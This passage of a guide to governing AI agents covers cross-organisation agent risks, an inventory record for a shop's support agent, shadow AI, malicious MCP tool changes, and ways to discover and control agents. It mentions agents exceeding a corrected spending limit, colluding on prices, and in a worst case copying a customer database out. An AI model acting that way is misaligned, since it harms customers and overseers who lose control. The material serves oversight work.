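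Reid and colleagues consulted some companies and found that few deliberately connect agents across parts of their business. Most organisations can therefore still use the controls of the singular tier. But an organisation can leave that tier without noticing. For example, the shop designed its support agent for human customers. If a customer sends an AI assistant to argue for a refund, the shop is dealing with an agent that it can neither inspect nor stop.

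Actions are harder to reverse in the federated tier. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer whose agent can spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, the buyer notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a purchase above the new limit. Inside one company, someone could cancel the order, but here the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process, and the seller may already have shipped the goods.

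The buyer could have prevented this without help by rechecking the agent's authority immediately before the purchase. Other controls need cooperation. The marketplace could require both agents to confirm the terms in a fixed format and give people time to cancel. The companies could also agree to keep logs that can be combined, because otherwise each has a record of only half the path.

Some harmful combinations of actions are visible only to the platform. Sellers' agents might each learn that competitors match price cuts and often match price rises too. They could then settle on high prices without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software, though not language models. Margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors. Each price change may be within a seller's permissions, so the platform has to look for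 patterns across all sellers' price changes.

In open environments, an organisation may not know how many parties it is dealing with. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could link the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people. One person with many agents can fake a good reputation or avoid any limit that applies to each agent separately. If the shop allowed each agent one refund, an attacker could register a hundred agents and claim a hundred refunds.

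Reid and colleagues see two options for such environments. Organisations can adopt voluntary standards for identity and reputation, though the infrastructure for these is still immature, or they can restrict what their own agents do. They review existing research and do not test their controls, but for a shop the second option is more practical today. The shop can limit refunds per paid order instead of per agent, so that a hundred agents asking about the same order still get only one refund.

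## Building the inventory of agents, tools and permissions

The shop can restrict its own agents only if it knows which ones it has and what each can access. It needs to maintain an inventory of its agents, their parts, their access and the people responsible for them. Each entry should be short enough to keep current, and detailed enough for an employee who has never seen the agent to shut it down at night.

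### A record for the support agent

The entry below is for the shop's customer-support agent, with invented names and dates. It includes a hash, a short code that software computes from a text. Changing a single character of the text changes the hash.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service; deputy: lead developer |
| Purpose | Answers order enquiries, issues refunds, writes sales reports. Not for hiring or pricing |
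| Model and version | "Model X", version 3.1, fixed until the shop has tested a newer one |
| Instructions | Version 14, in use since 2 November 2026; hash 7c1e90 |
| Tools | Refunds: write, $50 cap, 100 an hour. Email: write, only to the address on the ticket's account. Customer records: read, one customer at a time. Code: runs in a sandbox without network access. Memory: read and write, separate for each customer |
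| Credentials | Payment key: can issue refunds, cannot change bank details, expires 31 January. Email key: can only send. Database key: can only read |
| Data sources | Tickets (anyone can write one), customer records (private), sales data without names |
| Connected agents | None of the shop's own. Customers' AI assistants may write tickets |
| Worst-case action | Without controls: copies the customer database to an outside server. With controls: pays out $10,000 before staff notice, or emails false promises up to the hourly limit |
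| Last check | 20 November 2026: keys tested, hash unchanged |

The credentials field should list what a key permits, which may be more than its creator intended. PocketOS's founder had made a token to manage web addresses, and recording only that purpose would have made the token look harmless. The shop can check a key's permissions in the payment company's settings, or test whether a similar key in a test account allows an action that should be forbidden.

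The worst case has two entries because a manager who saw only the second might restore the sandbox's network access without realising what the block prevents.

The record needs more than a database's list of permissions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) divides an agent's authority into access to data and rights to draw inferences, use tools and act. Ordinary access control covers only access to data. Rights to draw inferences matter most for an agent like the CV screener.

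The shop can't complete the field for connected agents, because many agents are hard to recognise from outside. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gathered public information on 30 prominent agents. Six present themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser, seven publish stable details that websites can use to identify them, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. The shop should therefore assume that any ticket could come from an agent.

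### Why the list is hard to make and keep

Employees start using agents without telling anyone. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) treats this as a new form of shadow IT, technology that staff use without the IT department's approval. A chatbot in a browser at least sends its traffic through networks that many companies monitor. An agent on a laptop can run commands with all its user's rights. A developer can write one in a few dozen lines of code, with no product name or installer for a software inventory to find.

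A company can also acquire an agent when a supplier updates a product the company already has. Of the 30 agents in the index, 24 were released or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025. ChatGPT and Perplexity, for example, were released in 2022 and became agents later. A single update can therefore make an inventory wrong if it lists a sales program as ordinary software.

The supplier's documentation may not help much. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The gaps were largest for business agents, at 66%. Suppliers may tell a paying customer more, since the researchers used only public material and what companies volunteered, and companies gave substantive comments on only four of the agents. Even if the supplier cooperates, neither side can complete the record alone, because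 the supplier doesn't know what each customer connects to the agent and the customer can't inspect the model.

Agents often use a person's login. When an accountant's agent uses the accountant's login, the payment system's log doesn't show which of them issued a refund, and a list of accounts shows only the accountant. If the accountant is promoted and gets wider access, the agent gets it too, even though nobody decided that it should.

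Tools can change after approval, because whoever runs an MCP server can alter what its tools do or how it describes them to the model. Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a "rug pull". A tool that required an order number in March might require the customer's whole record in April. *AgentBound* (2025) describes several scanners that look for such changes. According to *Exposed by Design* (2026), registries report more than 21,000 MCP servers that anyone can reach over the internet, so employees have many to choose from.

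The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) is the largest count of these tools. It covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, which a language model sorted by whether they read data, analyse it or change something. People who checked samples agreed with the model 81% of the time. Tools that change something rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

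These figures measure what developers install, not what agents do. Stein had download data for only 3,854 servers and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. The data also exclude companies' private tools. Still, the trend is large enough that it is no longer safe to assume agents mostly read. The study recorded each server only once, so it can't show how often tools change after installation.

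Agents can create other agents and tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies note that some agents start sub-agents for parts of a task. A sub-agent may exist for only a minute, so a monthly check would probably never find it. In Stein's data, 62% of new servers in February 2026 showed signs of AI help in their first month, up from 6% in January 2025. A person probably asked for most of these servers, but building one now takes so little effort that nobody may think to report it.

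Canale and Soulis model what follows if some of these creations go on to create others:

**unapproved tools next month = (1 − δ + σφ) × tools now + ρ × employees who use unapproved agents**

Here δ is the share of tools that the company removes or people abandon each month, and φ is the share of tools that are themselves agents. Each of those agents makes σ new tools a month, and each employee's agents make ρ. If σφ is larger than δ, the number of tools grows exponentially even if no more employees start using agents.

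Their illustration implies a σφ of 0.10. If 5% of tools disappear each month (δ = 0.05), the stock grows by 5% a month before employees add anything. If 15% disappear, the stock settles at ten tools per employee, given by ρ ÷ (δ − σφ), or 0.5 ÷ 0.05. A company can deliberately remove only the tools it has found, so detection limits how far it can raise δ. But Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, and they don't claim that any company has passed the threshold.

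One permission often gives an agent others. For example, an agent that is allowed to upload code may be able to deploy it as a result. Even a complete list of an agent's direct permissions therefore leaves out some of what it can do.

### How combinations grow

Even a short list of tools allows more sequences than anyone can review. With n tools, and no tool used twice, there are n × (n − 1) ordered pairs and n × (n − 1) × (n − 2) ordered triples:

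| Tools | Ordered pairs | Ordered triples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 | 90 | 720 |
| 20 | 380 | 6,840 |
| 40 | 1,560 | 59,280 |

The order of tool calls matters because reading the customer database and then sending an email can leak data, while the reverse order usually can't. Twenty tools can form 6,840 ordered sequences of three different tools. At one minute each, a reviewer would need 114 hours, or almost three working weeks, to check them all. Adding a twenty-first tool would create another 1,140 sequences.

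Labelling each tool, instead of each sequence, with the three properties from Meta's Rule of Two can reduce this work. Twenty tools then need 60 yes-or-no answers. If six tools read private data and four others can send data out, 24 of the 380 pairs could cause a direct leak, and a reviewer can check those in a morning. The labels reveal the common dangerous sequences, though not all of them. Adding a tool takes three more answers instead of 1,140 sequence reviews.

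### Ways to build the inventory

Each method finds something different:

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Developers fill in a form for each agent | Agents that people forget, misjudge or hide |
| Identity registry | Each agent gets its own identity, and staff compare the list with the agents actually running | Agents that use a person's login |
| Bill of materials | The supplier lists the software, models and other parts in its product | Permissions that the customer grants later |
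| Gateway | Tool calls pass through one program, which logs them | Calls that go around it; access that no agent has used yet |
| Network discovery | Software matches traffic against a catalogue of online services | Models that run on the laptop itself; often, which program made the connection |
| Laptop scan | Software looks for installed agents, their settings and live connections | Very short runs; agents that run in the cloud |
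| Definition hash | Software raises an alarm when an agent's recorded definition changes | Unregistered agents; changes outside the definition |

Declarations are the best source for an agent's owner and purpose, which no scanner can reliably work out. ARC's assessments also start from what a team declares. But a declaration form depends on being filled in by the people whose agents the company most needs to find.

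The six cyber agencies recommend that an organisation regularly compare its registry with the agents that are running and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it. Refusing access gives owners a reason to register their agents, which they wouldn't have if nothing happened when an entry was missing. For example, if the payment system rejects an unregistered agent, its owner will promptly ask for an entry.

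Refusing unregistered agents works only if the system can tell an agent from a person. If an agent logs in with an accountant's password, the system treats it as the accountant and lets it in. The agencies therefore recommend giving each agent its own identity with its own keys or certificates. A company that suddenly refuses every unregistered key might stop its payroll, so it would be wise to spend a few weeks logging the requests it would refuse before it starts blocking them.

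A bill of materials lists an agent's components, so if someone finds a flaw in a piece of software, a company can look up which of its agents contain it. The agencies refer buyers of agents to US guidance on software bills of materials. For an agent, the list also needs the model and the MCP servers, with their versions. It would still not show that someone had given the agent write access to the accounts.

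A gateway gives the best evidence of what agents do, if they have no other way to reach their tools. *AgentBound* describes programs that sit between agents and MCP servers to inspect, log or limit calls. Companies may need to keep such logs themselves, since Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents either offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit. But a log of past calls can't show unused permissions, such as the PocketOS token's power to delete data.

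A definition hash detects changes to agents already in the inventory. Each time an agent starts, software collects its instructions, model version, list of tools, tool descriptions and permissions, puts them in a fixed order and computes a hash of them. If the hash differs from the one in the inventory, the software blocks the agent until someone approves the change.

The hash changes only when the agent's definition changes, so it would stay the same if a developer raised the refund cap from $50 to $500 in the payment software. The operator of an MCP server can also change what a tool does without changing its description. The shop should therefore include the cap and the keys' permissions in the definition, and still test the tools from time to time.

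### Finding agents that nobody declared

Software that looks only at behaviour has trouble finding home-made agents. An agent typically keeps a connection open and runs commands, but so do many programs that install or test software. Canale and Soulis use the term "behavioural twin" for a program that behaves exactly like an agent but connects to a service unrelated to AI. A detector that ignores which service a program connects to has to flag both the agent and its twin, or neither.

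The researchers' own detector, for Windows laptops, also checks the identity of the service and the software. They tested it on 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, five times each. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every harmless twin. The detector flagged none of the twins and found each agent in most of its five runs. They ran the test on one computer with agents they had made, so it can't show how many real agents the detector would miss.

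The detector's main weakness is timing. Only about one scan in three found an agent that ran on and off. But if each hourly scan had an independent one-in-three chance of finding the agent, eight scans in a working day would have a 96% chance of finding it at least once (1 − (2/3)⁸). Hourly scans would probably miss an agent that runs once for ten seconds.

The detector informs users and never blocks their agents. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking tools before a company knows which ones its staff use pushes staff towards less visible ones. A company can follow both this approach and the agencies' advice by refusing unregistered agents at the payment system and asking people to register the ones on their laptops.

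### What organisations know about their agents

Independent figures on how many organisations can list all their agents seem to be missing. Canale and Soulis collect related findings from surveys by Microsoft with LinkedIn, by IBM and by a security vendor, and from a 2025 global study of 48,000 people:

| Survey | Finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024, 31,000 people | 78% of people who use AI at work bring their own tools | Microsoft sells AI tools to employers; the figure covers chatbots too |
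| Global study, 2025 | 44% of employees have used AI against company policy, and 61% have hidden their use | Relies on what people admit; covers all AI |
| IBM, 2025, organisations that had suffered a breach | 37% had policies to manage AI or detect unapproved use | IBM sells security products; a policy is not a list |
| Security vendor, nearly 10,000 developers' environments | 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server | Developers are likely to have more than other staff |
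| The same vendor, its own customers | Security teams see about a third of the AI in use | The vendor sells software that finds the rest |

The last figure addresses the question most directly but is the least reliable, because the customers had chosen to buy discovery software and the vendor benefits if other companies worry. The global study supports the narrower conclusion that a company relying on declarations alone will probably miss much of what its employees use, because so many of them conceal it. None of the surveys shows how many of the unlisted tools could do serious harm, and one agent with access to the payment system may matter more than a hundred forgotten drafting assistants.

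### Banks' model inventories

Banks have the longest experience with such lists. They keep inventories of their statistical models, such as those that estimate which borrowers will fail to repay. From 2011, US banks followed SR 11-7, a letter from regulators. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the letter led banks to invest heavily in documentation and periodic checks. Banks, especially small ones, also came to apply it more rigidly than regulators had intended.

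The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April, describes a comprehensive inventory of models as common practice and lets each bank decide how much detail to record. The inventory should hold enough information for the bank to understand the risk of each model and of all of them together. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

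A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls. A bank can therefore follow the guidance fully without having a list of its agents. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy CRA, reported in July that regulators planned to ask for information on both kinds of AI.

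The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has since filled part of the gap. Its bulletin of 4 November, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), introduced a framework for OCC examiners that applies to agents. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

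A bank could easily leave a simple agent out of its model inventory. The Federal Reserve's definition of a model excludes software that just follows fixed rules, and a footnote excludes agents. An inventory of agents therefore has to include software based on what it can do, however simple it is.

The OCC's framework also lets human oversight influence an agent's risk class, which creates the same problem as MSD's levels if the overseer approves by habit. The framework sets no expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have a similar aid. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

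Two practices from the banks' inventories would suit agents well. The Federal Reserve's guidance lets a bank do little more with an unimportant model than identify it and watch for conditions that would make it important. A company could give a drafting assistant a one-line entry and require a full record as soon as someone gives the assistant a tool that can change something. The guidance also advises banks to look for models that depend on the same data or assumptions. Agents may depend on the same credential, MCP server or model, since nearly all the agents in the index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

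The comparison has limits. A bank usually validates a model before first using it, and the model's output is an estimate. An agent can become able to take new actions in an afternoon because someone in another department widened a permission. A yearly review may be enough for a credit model that changes slowly, but it would leave an agent's record wrong for months.

### Which to do first

A company has some reason to finish its inventory before setting any controls, because a few duties depend on knowing every agent. An employer in the EU needs to know whether any of its agents screens job applicants, even an agent that can't change anything. And when an MCP server turns out to be malicious, the company has to find everyone who uses it.

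But the list may never be complete, and the company already knows which of its systems it can't afford to lose. It can work backwards from those:

1. Choose the systems where a wrong change would do the most harm, such as payments, the customer database, live deployment and backups.
2. List every account, key and token that can write to each one.
3. Find out who or what uses each credential, from the system's own logs.
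4. Trace one step further back, to anyone who can change the program that uses the credential or read the file that contains it.
5. Delete the credentials nobody needs, give each agent its own, and refuse the rest.

Suppose the shop's payment company lists four keys that can issue refunds. The website uses one and the support agent uses another. The third belongs to the accountant, but the log shows refunds at three in the morning, which turn out to come from an agent on the accountant's laptop. The fourth is a test key from 2024 that nobody has used since, so the shop removes it. The shop has found both the undeclared agent and the forgotten key without asking anyone to fill in a form.

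This search also covers unregistered agents, because any agent that changes the payment system needs access to it. It misses credentials that can only read private data, so the shop should repeat the search for those, since they can cause leaks. The shop should also briefly survey staff about what they use agents for, because a search for write access would never find a tool that only ranks people. Step 1 depends on judgement, because an apparently unimportant system may hold the password to an important one.

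Most organisations do better to start with their valuable systems and build the wider list at the same time. Within days, the shop could set its payment system to refuse unregistered keys, while the survey of staff laptops takes a month.
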